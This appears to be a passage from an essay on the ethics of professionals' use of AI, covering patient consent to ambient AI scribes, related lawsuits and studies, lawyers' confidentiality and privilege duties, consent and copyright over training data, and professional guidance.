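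The vendor may also have easier access to the recording than the patient. In August 2026 a trial court in Washington State ruled that Gail Raphael had no right to the recording of a telehealth visit that ended with the doctor withdrawing from her care. State law lets patients see their health records but exempts material compiled solely for administrative purposes. Henry reports in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that the judge put the AI scribe's audio in that category. Henry writes for the American Medical Association, which had supported the clinic in a brief that compared the recording to dictation or handwritten notes.

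The ruling binds no other court and depends on the wording of one state's law. But if other courts follow it, a patient who finds a mistake in her note will often have no way to prove what she said. Doctors should mention this when they ask for consent, since some patients may agree to a recording partly because they assume it will protect them too.

### How many patients agree, and to what

Lawrence and colleagues tested how much patients' consent to an AI scribe depends on what they are told about it. After a brief description, 84 of the 103 patients (81.6%) agreed to its use. After a longer one, which covered its AI features, the storage of data and the companies involved, 57 (55.3%) agreed. The longer description added all these details at once, so the study cannot show which of them put people off. But about a quarter of the sample would have agreed to something they did not want once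 they knew more about it. Nearly all the patients (101 of 103) said that who could access the recording was important to their decision, so a description that omits this leaves out information they want.

The researchers recruited volunteer patients through a commercial survey app and paid them $30 each. All had met a scribe at an earlier visit, and more than four-fifths had a college degree. Several of the questions were hypothetical, and it is easier to refuse a scribe on a phone than in front of a doctor, so the study probably overstates how many people would refuse in a consulting room.

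Refusal rates from real visits probably understate patients' objections. Kaiser Permanente, a large health system in California, found that fewer than 0.5% of patients refused over more than 2.5 million uses, with notice given by signs or a spoken explanation. These patients had a doctor waiting for an answer and may have known little about how their data would be used. The low rate could mean that nearly all of them were happy, or that few realised they had a choice.

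The largest patient survey, reported in *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026), found that 73.6% of 2,202 patients at Stanford's clinics wanted their clinician to use the scribe again, and 18.9% did not. Only patients whose visit had involved a scribe received the survey, so it left out anyone who had declined. The question also called the scribe "the secure recording AI tool", which reassures patients about security, a worry for many of them. Three-fifths of the respondents were 70 or older, and the researchers did not know how many people had ignored the survey.

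A smaller British survey, *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026), asked 55 people in the waiting room of a fracture clinic near London how they wanted to give permission for ambient AI. Of the respondents, 43.6% wanted the clinic to ask every time it used the technology, 21.8% chose the nearly identical option of consent at every visit, and 10.9% were content to agree once for all future visits. A further 21.8% preferred that doctors not use AI at all. Only six people thought they understood the technology very well. The sample is too small for the percentages to be precise, but the preference for repeated consent is clear.

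Patients' reactions to an AI scribe also depend on the subject of the visit. In New York, most patients said that a scribe would not change how they behaved at a routine examination, but 35% expected to censor themselves about mental health, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illicit activity. This is a medical problem as well as a privacy problem, because a doctor who does not hear about a patient's drug use may prescribe something dangerous.

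For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto in late 2024 and watched five of them work. Seven suspected that patients held things back because of the AI scribe. Fifteen described the conversation about consent as a burden. One doctor at a rural walk-in clinic needed two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute appointment to explain the scribe to a new patient. When patients asked where the data went, some doctors did not know. Most of the doctors had chosen their own scribe without any training from a clinic.

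Some of the Toronto doctors did not mention the scribe to patients whom they expected to find it stressful. One said that she usually kept quiet about it in very sensitive appointments to avoid adding to the patient's distress. Huang and colleagues do not say whether the scribe was off during those visits. If it was off, the doctor was being considerate, and the patient lost only the chance to agree to its use. If it was on, the doctor recorded the patients most likely to refuse, without asking them, when they had most reason to refuse. A clinic can remove this ambiguity by keeping the scribe off unless someone has asked the patient.

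### Lawsuits over recorded consultations

In late 2025 a patient named Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, for recording him with the Abridge software without telling him. According to de Marco's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, Saucedo says he found out only when he read the notes of a July appointment, which stated that he had been told of the recording and had consented. He says neither was true, and his lawyers allege that the software inserted such statements into charts automatically. They estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients.

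The allegation about the notes is more serious than the allegation about the recording. A consent entry in a medical record lets a court or regulator check later whether somebody asked for consent. If software adds the entry regardless, even the true entries prove nothing. A doctor who signs a note with a false entry also vouches for a conversation that never took place. This is a worse failure to verify than missing a wrong dose, because the doctor knows whether the conversation happened.

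Sharp declined to comment on the allegations. The case was still open in April 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, published in May by Farley and Saladrigas, two lawyers at Holland & Knight, lists the Sharp case among those for companies to watch, along with *Stewart v. Kurien*, another California suit that alleges false consent entries.

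In April 2026 three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other Californian health systems, in federal court. They say they received no clear notice that an AI system would record them or that the audio would leave the clinic. They also allege that the two organisations gave clinicians no standard script, provided no reliable light or sound to show that recording was under way, and never obtained the written authorisation that Californian medical privacy law requires. Such an authorisation names the recipient, states the purpose and duration, and tells the patient she can revoke it. Alston Privacy, a blog by the law firm Alston & Bird, reported that month that the case was at an early stage and that no court had tested the allegations.

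Abridge is not a defendant in the Sutter case, and EMARKETER notes that Abridge's website offers clinicians a script for asking permission. If the allegations are true, patients were not asked even though asking would have been easy and a script was available. Lawrence and colleagues reviewed vendors' published material and found that vendors largely leave consent to the hospital. The hospital often leaves it to a doctor who is short of time.

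Californian law allows patients to claim $5,000 for each illegal recording without proving any loss, so if a court awarded that sum to 100,000 patients, the total would be $500 million. Patients have begun to sue in other states too. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. In Ohio, a parent alleges that Dayton Children's Hospital let Abridge use recordings of children to improve its product, and that nobody told her family that the scribe was on. The hospital strongly disputes this, according to *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026).

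Courts have reached different results in early cases on other AI recording tools. In November 2025 a federal court in California let a case proceed against Invoca, whose software analyses calls to its clients' customer service lines. The judge treated the company as a possible eavesdropper because it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, and the plaintiff alleged that it did so. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics, because the transcription was part of the service that the telephone company sold. That claim relied only on federal law, which generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation agrees. California requires everyone's agreement, so a doctor's consent alone is not enough there.

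### What lawyers have to tell clients

The American Bar Association's ethics committee addressed consent in Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024. American lawyers may not reveal information about a client's case without the client's informed consent, with some exceptions, such as disclosures implicitly authorized as part of the work. The committee was most concerned about "self-learning" tools, which may use what one person types to answer somebody else. If a lawyer describes a client's secret merger plans to such a tool, a later user could see part of them in an answer. This could happen even within one firm, where the later user might be a colleague who represents a competitor and is not supposed to see the file.

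The committee therefore requires a lawyer to get the client's informed consent before putting client information into a self-learning tool, and a boilerplate clause in the engagement letter is not sufficient. The lawyer has to explain why she wants to use the tool, what kinds of information it will receive, how others might use that information against the client, and how the client might benefit. A boilerplate clause cannot do this because the client signs it at the start of the case, before anyone knows which documents will matter or which tool the firm will be using a year later.

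A lawyer who asks a chatbot for general ideas about cross-examination, without mentioning the case, reveals nothing about the client and needs no consent. The reason for the strict rule also largely disappears if the firm's contract forbids the vendor to train on the firm's data or show it to others. The committee expects the lawyer to check this by reading the contract or getting advice from someone who has read it.

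Clients can also lose protection through their own use of AI. Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with her lawyer out of court. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal court in Manhattan, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence and later gave them to his lawyers. FBI agents had seized the documents when they searched his home.

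Rakoff gave several reasons. Claude is not a lawyer, and the conversations were not confidential because the privacy policy for Heppner's account allowed the company to collect what he typed, train on it and disclose it to the authorities. Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use the tool, and sending them the documents afterwards could not make the documents privileged. A related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit, but it did not apply because his lawyers had not directed the work. Rakoff left open whether the result would change if a lawyer had.

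The reasoning about the privacy policy seems too broad. Email companies also reserve the right to hand messages to the authorities, and courts do not usually hold that this makes a client's emails to her lawyer public. But the court could have reached the same outcome without that argument, because no lawyer took part in the conversations. The same month, a different federal judge protected the ChatGPT material of a woman who was representing herself in a Michigan employment case.

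Lawyers should warn clients at the first meeting that sharing legal advice with a chatbot may waive privilege. A worried client is quite likely to paste her lawyer's letter into a chatbot and ask what it means. Rakoff thought that Heppner would have waived privilege in anything his lawyers had told him by sharing it with Claude. A client who does this has consented to the chatbot's terms only by clicking a button, and may have given up a privilege worth far more than the explanation.

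### Whether consent is the right requirement

The case for asking permission rests on a short argument:

1. A professional may pass on what a client has told her in confidence only with the client's permission.
2. A professional who uses an outside company's AI tool passes it on.
3. So she needs the client's permission to use the tool.

The first premise is too strong. Doctors send blood samples to laboratories and lawyers store files with cloud companies without asking patients or clients about each supplier. American health privacy law lets a doctor share records with a contractor who signs a suitable agreement. In the European Union, consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and hospitals usually rely instead on the need to provide care. California's medical privacy law also has an exception for companies that process medical data for a provider, which Sutter and MemorialCare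 may invoke.

These exceptions are reasonable because a patient cannot inspect a vendor's servers, and signing a form does not make them safer. A regulator or a hospital's security team can do more to protect her. Someone who relies on consent may even put less effort into safeguards, because the form seems to shift the risk to the patient. Some of the New York clinicians asked why they needed consent for the scribe at all, when it was part of how they wrote notes.

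The laboratory, however, uses the blood sample only to answer the doctor's question. The exceptions fit a vendor that uses a recording in the same limited way. They fit badly if the vendor also uses the recording to improve its product, because that serves the vendor rather than the patient. She may be glad to contribute, as many people are to medical research, but this is a separate request, and needing treatment does not mean she has agreed to it.

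Scribes also differ from dictation, to which the medical associations compared them in the Washington case. A doctor who dictates a note speaks his own summary, whereas a scribe captures everything that anyone in the room says. When a man seeing a Toronto doctor mentioned that his wife's leg hurt as well, the remark ended up in the man's note. She was not a patient at that visit, and a form her husband had signed could not have covered her. Alston Privacy therefore advises clinics to inform spouses and carers as well.

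The first premise can be narrowed to meet these objections. A professional needs permission when she captures much more information than the client would expect, as with a recording, or lets an outsider use the information for its own purposes. If a drafting tool's vendor neither keeps the client's information nor learns from it, telling the client and respecting any objection should be enough. The American Bar Association drew a similar distinction between self-learning tools and others.

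### When the client cannot easily refuse

One New York doctor asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" A patient may fear that refusing will annoy the doctor or make the visit worse. Clinicians told Lawrence and colleagues that the difference in power between doctor and patient was one reason good consent was hard to get during a visit. A patient in the same study wanted to know whether she could opt out or whether the office would now always work this way.

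Refusing consent becomes harder as professionals come to depend on AI tools. Suppose a clinic shortens its appointments from 15 minutes to 12 because an AI scribe saves three minutes of typing. A patient who refuses the scribe then gets three minutes less of her doctor's attention. Lewis (2026), in *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box*, argues that healthcare needs rules on privacy and control over recordings before it comes to depend on these tools.

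Under European data protection law, consent is invalid if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse without suffering for it, so regulators discourage public bodies from relying on it. If a clinic cannot work without an AI scribe, asking patients for consent is a pretence. It would be more honest to tell them how the clinic works, give them strong safeguards, and let those who object see a doctor who writes their own notes.

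A clinic can usually give patients a real chance to refuse without much expense. Several patients and doctors in New York preferred that a receptionist or an online form ask for consent before the visit, so that nobody had to turn down the doctor in person. Others pointed out that people agree to forms without reading them. Lawrence and colleagues recommend informing patients beforehand and briefly confirming their consent in the room, separately from the general consent to treatment. The clinic should also keep up its way of working without AI and allow the few extra minutes that it takes.

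The same test applies to lawyers and accountants, but a client who refuses AI and pays by the hour may pay more because the work takes longer. The higher charge is not a penalty, provided it reflects the actual extra time. A large company can weigh the cost or choose another firm, but the legal aid tenant can do neither, so her lawyer has to take more care to choose a tool she would have no good reason to refuse.

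### When disclosure lowers trust

Consent requires disclosure, but disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust. In 13 experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people consistently placed less trust in professors, analysts, designers, investment funds and others who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. Students' trust in a professor, for instance, fell by about 16% when he disclosed using AI for grading. The effect persisted however the disclosure was worded, and even when disclosure was compulsory. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a sense that using AI departs from how people expect the work to be done. Participants who liked technology reacted less strongly, but still lost some trust.

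Clients may lose trust in professionals who disclose that they use AI, which gives professionals a reason to keep quiet. Disclosure may also sometimes harm clients. A patient who refuses an AI scribe after being told about it could end up with a worse note, written from memory at the end of the day. Doctors who check the scribe's drafts well may lose more of a patient's trust than they deserve to.

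In one of the experiments, people whom somebody else exposed as AI users lost more trust than those who had disclosed it themselves, which weakens the case for silence. Saucedo says he learned of the AI scribe from his own medical notes, and he sued. Professionals who don't disclose their use of AI risk the client discovering it through a log, a leaked document or an invented reference, and that risk grows as more records of AI use exist.

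When a professional keeps clients' trust by not disclosing her use of AI, that trust rests on a false belief about how she works, so it does not show whether she deserves it. Clients cannot easily judge the quality of the work, so they need to know the facts about it that they would care about. The experiments do show that purely voluntary disclosure is unfair, because honest professionals lose trust while silent competitors keep it. A rule requiring the whole profession to disclose spreads that loss evenly, even if it does not remove it.

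Disclosure can be short. In the fracture clinic survey, nearly a quarter of respondents said they would rather not be told about AI in their consultation. A person can validly decline details, as patients sometimes decline to hear the odds of an operation, as long as the details remain available. A doctor could say in two sentences that the tool records the visit, that an outside company processes the audio and keeps it temporarily, and that the patient can say no, and then offer a page with the rest.

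### Withdrawing consent during a visit

A patient who agrees to an AI scribe at the start of a visit does not yet know what she will say. One of the Toronto doctors described a patient who consented and later asked her to turn the scribe off. Another had a patient who did not want a very sensitive matter recorded, even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. Huang and colleagues' participants thought that such patients objected more to an outsider recording the moment than to what would happen to the data.

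Consent to a recording is therefore better understood as lasting only while the patient is content with it. She can withdraw it only if she remembers that the scribe is on. A visible light would help, as would a doctor's offer to pause the recording when the conversation turns to abuse, sex or drugs. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that patients might also agree in advance to a scribe for routine visits but exclude, for example, mental health appointments.

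Stopping an AI scribe does not affect the audio it has already recorded. Under European law, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal likewise does not make earlier use of the data unlawful. The doctor therefore has to know what happens to the audio already on the vendor's servers and whether he can have it erased. The plaintiffs in the Sutter case allege that patients had no reliable way to stop the processing or require deletion. If a doctor cannot promise erasure, he should say so before he starts recording, because the patient may then choose to keep the scribe off.

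A patient can refuse to let an AI scribe write up what she tells her doctor about her drinking, but she usually cannot require him to leave it out of her notes, and he should not let her think she can. Whatever she decides about the audio recording, he still needs an accurate record of what she said, and he can write that part himself.

Training a model on patient recordings is the hardest use to reverse, because a company can delete an audio file but cannot easily remove what a model has learned from it. If a clinic's vendor trains on recordings, the clinic should ask patients to consent to this separately from the AI scribe, with "no" as the default. The vendor should also wait some weeks before training on any recording, so that patients who read their notes at home can still change their minds.

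## Consent of the people whose work trained the tools

Developers of large language models gathered most of their training text from the web and from large collections of books, so they had no contact with most of the people who wrote it. By contrast, a clinic that wants to train a model on its patients' recordings knows whom to ask for consent. If gathering the text this way wronged the writers, professionals who earn money with the tools may share some responsibility.

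### Three groups with different complaints

The largest group consists of authors, artists and programmers whose published work developers collected. They published it for people to read or use, and some now find that a tool can produce something similar for much less than they charge. They usually have no contract with the developer, and many cannot find out whether their work was in the training data.

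Customers of online services have a contract, but they may not know what it allows. Figma sells software for designing websites and apps. In May 2026, Farley and Saladrigas listed *Khan v. Figma*, a proposed nationwide class action, among the suits companies should watch. The complaint alleges that Figma changed its terms of service and enrolled customers in "Content Training" by default. If the allegation is true, customers who did nothing let Figma train AI on their designs. A freelance designer's files may also show a client's unreleased product, and the designer cannot consent for the client.

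The third group is professionals whose own work trains a tool that may replace them. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how editors at Thomson Reuters write headnotes (short statements of the legal points in a judgment) for the research service Westlaw. The company used the headnotes to train its own AI search tool. When a competitor copied them, a Thomson Reuters spokesperson told Law360 that others could not use its editors' content "without our consent". This meant the company's consent, because employers normally own the copyright in what their staff write at work. The law did not require anyone to ask the editors, though they may have been happy with this. Tan and Hoffmann (2026), in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, say that training AI on professionals' output and then replacing them is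 worth discussing, but do not take the question further.

### The consent gap

Even asking everyone for permission might not be enough. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue that people can agree to the collection of their data but cannot meaningfully agree to everything a generative system might later produce from it. They call this the "consent gap".

The scope problem is that nobody can describe in advance what the person is agreeing to. A voice actor might let a company use his recordings to build a tool for narrating audiobooks, and the same model could then imitate him endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. Pistilli and Trevelin also use the example of Clearview AI, which gathered billions of photographs from social media and other sites for a facial recognition tool that police forces use. Clearview never asked the people in the photographs, who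 did not know and so could not refuse. The voice actor's case is more complicated because he did consent, but his consent could not cover the later uses.

Consent to training is hard to withdraw. As with patients' recordings, deleting a file does not remove what a model has learned from it. The French data protection authority recommends that developers who still have the training data retrain their models periodically to honour deletion requests, unless the burden would be disproportionate. Retraining a large model is very expensive.

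Researchers have proposed a method called SISA that reduces the retraining needed to remove someone's work. The developer splits the training data into, for example, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove one person's essay, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it, which takes roughly a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain them all. However, developers usually train a large language model as a single network on all the data, and the method has no effect on text that a model has already produced.

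Pistilli and Trevelin call the third problem the autonomy trap. Consent, which is meant to let people exercise control over their lives, can later reduce that control. Someone who lets a lender collect her financial history may help build a system that later classes her as a bad risk and refuses her a mortgage.

The autonomy trap is the weakest of the three, because people often make binding choices that limit them later, such as signing a long lease. The borrower made such a choice if she understood how the lender might use her history. If she did not, her case is another example of the scope problem. The scope problem also applies less widely than it seems to. A novelist can validly sell film rights without knowing what the film will be like, and blood donors can agree to future research that nobody has planned yet. Such open-ended consent is reasonable when there are enforced limits on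 the use. The voice actor could agree to any audiobook under a contract that bars all other uses, if the company can control who uses the model.

The problem of timing is harder to solve by contract. Objections made after training come too late to have much effect, which is another reason to ask for consent beforehand.

### Ways of obtaining consent

An opt-in rule lets a company train only on the work of people who have said yes, while an opt-out rule lets it train on everyone's work except that of people who have said no. Suppose that 30 of a service's 1,000 customers would opt out under one rule and only 100 would opt in under the other. The remaining 870 would accept either default, so their silence is little evidence of what they want. Silence is not authorisation, whether it comes from these customers or from a patient who says nothing when a doctor turns on an AI scribe. An opt-out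 is fairer if the company clearly tells people about it, waits before it starts training, and makes refusing easy.

Opting out is harder for authors than for customers, because work on the web has many copies and each developer may need a separate refusal. Website owners often use a file called robots.txt to ask that software not collect their pages, but developers have no legal duty to obey the file itself. Pistilli and Trevelin cite an audit that found sites were rapidly adding restrictions, which often contradicted the sites' own terms of service.

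European Union law relies on opting out. Companies may copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved that right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. In December 2025, an appeal court in Hamburg rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit organisation that had compiled a large dataset for training image models. One reason was that the photo agency's terms banned automated copying only in ordinary language, and the photographer had not shown that software could interpret such a ban in 2021, when LAION made its copy.

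Licensing lets owners set a price or refuse. PYMNTS reports that Warner Music settled its lawsuits against the AI music companies Suno and Udio and planned to launch music platforms with them. Licensing works best for owners of large collections, and the owner is often not the person who did the work. In 2024, academics complained that the publisher Taylor & Francis had sold Microsoft access to their writing without consulting them.

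In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) supports OpenAI's defence in a lawsuit by newspapers and authors, arguing that licensing at internet scale is impossible. This is probably right for ordinary web pages. If a developer offered one dollar each for a billion pages, finding the owners would cost far more than paying them. The argument is much less convincing for books and newspapers, which have identifiable publishers. A levy could help with other work. Germany has long charged makers of copying equipment a fee, which collecting societies distribute to authors. But a levy pays people for the use of their work without letting them refuse.

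Collective bargaining suits the third group best. Suppose a firm needs old memos from 30 of its 50 tax advisers to train a drafting tool, and offers each adviser $2,000 for permission to use theirs. No adviser can stop the tool by refusing alone, so each may as well take the money, and all 50 may consent to a tool that none of them wanted. By negotiating together, they could refuse or demand something more useful, such as a guarantee of their jobs.

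The American screen actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, made agreements with two AI voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ, that let members opt in or out and gave them some say over how the companies use their voices. Pistilli and Trevelin think it is unclear how well these agreements protect actors. Most lawyers, accountants and software engineers do not belong to a union, and their professional bodies do not usually bargain with employers.

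### The law at the end of 2026

American copyright law allows some uses of a work without the owner's permission, under a doctrine called fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. They are more likely to allow a "transformative" use, meaning one that serves a new purpose. AI companies argue that training is transformative because a model learns patterns from books instead of republishing them.

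Two federal judges in California ruled on this argument in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria thought that training without permission would usually be unlawful, but ruled for Meta because the authors had not presented the right evidence. Contreras (2026), a law professor, attributes that result to poor lawyering.

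The first federal appeal court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. In September 2026, it held in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that it was not fair use for ROSS, a start-up, to copy 2,243 Westlaw headnotes to train a legal search engine. ROSS had asked for a licence and Thomson Reuters had refused, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. ROSS's aim of replacing Westlaw counted heavily against it. However, its product was not generative AI, because it only returned passages from real judgments. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers still expect the parties in generative AI cases to test the court's reasoning.

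Not all writers want courts to restrict training. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a "disservice to fair use". A broad right to refuse would also affect scholars and critics, who rely on using other people's work without asking.

In the most closely watched case, the one in which Sag filed his brief, publishers including the New York Times accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing copyright in 10.8 million works. On 2 November, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the main ruling was still to come. The Justice Department has told the court that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

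European courts have disagreed about whether an AI model contains the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models returned the lyrics of well-known German songs almost word for word in response to simple requests. It held that the models had stored the lyrics and that the rule allowing companies to copy works for analysis did not cover that storage. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that an image model made by Stability AI did not store copies of Getty Images' photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain.

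A judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz* in July 2026. It pays about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, and rights holders filed claims for 91% of them. Authors whose contracts are still in force split the money equally with their publishers by default, and many resent this, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Books without a timely copyright registration did not qualify. Appeals filed in August may delay payment.

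The settlement compensates authors for piracy but does not give them a say over training. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that it covers only Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the books up to August 2025, and requires the company to destroy the pirated files. Anthropic told the court that none of its commercially released models had been trained on those files. Authors can still sue over future conduct and over the models' output.

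### Whether users share in the wrong

A lawyer or programmer who uses one of these tools did not collect anybody's work. The argument that she nevertheless has some responsibility runs as follows:

1. Developers took people's work to train their tools without consent.
2. Taking it wronged those people.
3. A practitioner who uses such a tool supports the wrong or profits from it.
4. So she has reason to stop using the tool or to pay the people whom its developer wronged.

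Much of the material that trained these tools was used without its creators' permission, but some was out of copyright and some came with permission. Programmers who answer questions on Stack Overflow publish under a licence that lets anyone reuse their answers with credit, so they have agreed to the reuse but not to being left uncredited.

Defenders of AI companies argue that training, like human learning, does not require permission. In their view, a young lawyer who reads hundreds of judgments and textbooks does not need the writers' permission to use what she learned. Judge Alsup accepted a version of this comparison and likened the authors' complaint to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write. Judge Chhabria rejected it because a child who learns to write cannot produce countless competing books in a few hours.

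The comparison with a young lawyer learning from a textbook shows that learning from a work without permission is not wrong in itself. Critics and parodists also use works whose authors would have refused, and readers benefit. But the lawyer or a library usually paid for the textbook, and she can write for only a limited number of clients. A developer who downloads pirated books wrongs their authors much as any other pirate would. A developer who buys the books does not wrong their authors merely by learning from them, but may wrong them by using their work to undercut them without offering a share of the proceeds. Such a wrong seems plausible for an illustrator whose style customers can now get for pennies, and much less so for someone who once posted a holiday review.

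One objection to the third premise is that a single user makes no difference, since no company will change its plans over one subscription. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has answered a similar argument about buying chicken. If a shop orders chickens in crates of 25, most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 makes the shop order another crate, so each purchase adds one chicken on average. AI subscriptions work similarly if developers train more models when they earn more. The user's contribution is tiny, but the share of the remedy she could fairly owe is also tiny. If 50 million subscribers divided a bill the size of the Anthropic settlement, each would pay $30.

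Benefiting from a wrong is also different from contributing to it. Some nerve surgeons still consult an anatomical atlas by Eduard Pernkopf, a Viennese Nazi whose artists drew the bodies of executed prisoners. Publishers stopped printing it in the 1990s, so a surgeon who uses an old copy does not support the crime, although she may owe it to the victims to tell her patients and colleagues where the drawings came from. That crime was far worse than anything AI companies have done to authors, but the surgeon only benefits from it, whereas a practitioner who pays for an AI tool may also help to fund further data collection. The practitioner is therefore mainly responsible for future collection, and less so if the developer starts to buy licences.

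Professionals can directly add other people's work to the training data if their accounts allow the AI company to train on what they type. A consultant does this, for example, by pasting a competitor's paid report into such an account.

Even if all three premises hold, they give the practitioner only a reason to avoid the tools, which she has to weigh against her duty to her clients. A legal aid lawyer who gave up AI could defend fewer tenants, who did nothing to the people whose work trained it. Her duty to her clients has limits, and she may not steal documents to help them. But theft would be her own wrong, whereas using a lawful tool makes her at most a small contributor to someone else's, and the tenants' need outweighs that. An accountant who uses AI to polish emails has a weaker case, because his clients would hardly notice if he stopped.

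Paying the authors is difficult because there is no fund for users to pay into. A lawyer can choose a supplier that licenses its training data, if its tool is about as good, and keep buying the law reports, books and journals she relies on. Large firms can do more, since a supplier that would ignore one lawyer may respond to a firm with 500. European Union law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, which buyers can use as a starting point.

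### How many practitioners avoid AI for this reason

Few practitioners seem to avoid generative AI because of how developers trained it. The best evidence is *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025), which covered 868 scientists who write code for their research. Of 210 written answers about why people did not use AI tools for programming, 45 (21%) raised ethical concerns. The question went only to those who had never tried the tools or had given them up, so the 21% does not apply to scientists in general. The 45 are about 5% of the whole sample.

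Not everyone with ethical concerns was worried about training. The most common concern was the environment, raised in 25 answers. AI companies and their practices were criticised in 24, including one from the scientist who wrote that "the training of AI is basically theft". Some answers raised several concerns. At most, about 3% of the sample gave the treatment of authors as a reason for avoiding the tools. Just as many people (45) avoided them to develop their own skills, and 41 because the tools did not save them time.

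The sample was not random, and nearly all of the respondents were academics in the United States. Academics may find it easier to refuse AI than a lawyer whose firm bills by the hour or a programmer whose employer expects him to use an agent. O'Brien and colleagues did not ask the scientists who used AI whether they had ethical concerns, so the survey cannot show how many use it with misgivings.

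## Ethical frameworks for practitioners

Since 2023, professional bodies, regulators, governments and academics have published many documents advising professionals on how to use AI responsibly. Most contain similar requirements, but the consequences of ignoring them vary widely.

### Principles, codes, guidance and law

Principles state broad values. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) published six for AI in health care, covering autonomy, safety, transparency, responsibility, equity and sustainability. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, propose five for people who write requests to language models, including humility about one's own knowledge and avoiding deceptive framing. They object, for example, to asking a model for an "objective analysis" that demonstrates why stricter migration controls improve social cohesion, because the request dictates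 the conclusion and presents it as evidence. This advice is useful to a consultant whose client wants a particular answer, but nobody will check whether she follows it.

A code of conduct is a set of rules that a profession enforces against its members. American states, for example, can suspend or disbar lawyers who break their rules of professional conduct. Most codes are older than generative AI, so professional bodies issue technical guidance on how existing duties apply to it. The American Bar Association's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), better known as Formal Opinion 512, covers duties such as competence, supervision and the protection of client information. Law applies to people whether or not they belong to a profession, and courts or regulators enforce it.

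The New York State Bar Association's 96-page guidelines on AI, approved on 31 October, are advisory and do not amend the state's rules of professional conduct (Captain Compliance, *New York Bar Tells Lawyers*, 2026). However, a court rule called Part 161 has bound lawyers in New York's state courts since 1 June. Under this rule, lawyers may prepare court papers with AI and need not disclose it, but they must review the papers carefully (New York Unified Court System, *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System*, 2026). A lawyer who ignores the bar association's guidelines risks punishment only if she also breaks a binding rule, such as Part 161 or the rules of conduct.

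A professional code can be stricter than the law. New York law lets people record calls they take part in, but lawyers may not record a client without the client's consent, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Talking to AI Could Talk You Out of Attorney-Client Privilege*. A lawyer who checked only the statute before recording a client with an AI notetaker could therefore break her profession's rules. In August 2026 the New York City Bar Association concluded that lawyers may use AI to record and summarise conversations with nonclients if they have permission. Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls* reports that it also advised them to think twice before doing so.

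Some lawyers want to turn guidance into enforceable rules. According to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*, a committee of the same association has proposed a national framework within the Model Rules, the American Bar Association's template for the states' codes. Including the framework in the Model Rules would give it more force but make it harder to revise, and advice about AI goes out of date quickly. In January 2026, staff at ICAS, the Scottish accountants' body, reviewed predictions that finance professionals had made in 2016. Herman reports in *AI in accountancy* that hardly anyone had mentioned AI. A profession could use its code for duties that should outlast any particular tool, such as checking, and leave advice about agents or chatbots to guidance that it can update every year.

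### What lawyers' bodies ask for

According to Katz (2026), in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*, the New York association hopes that its guidelines will keep legal decisions "in human hands" and reduce bias in legal proceedings. The guidelines follow the order of lawyers' existing duties, with separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work, recording and summarising conversations, telling clients about AI and getting their consent, charging fees, maintaining confidentiality, and using agents with authority to act.

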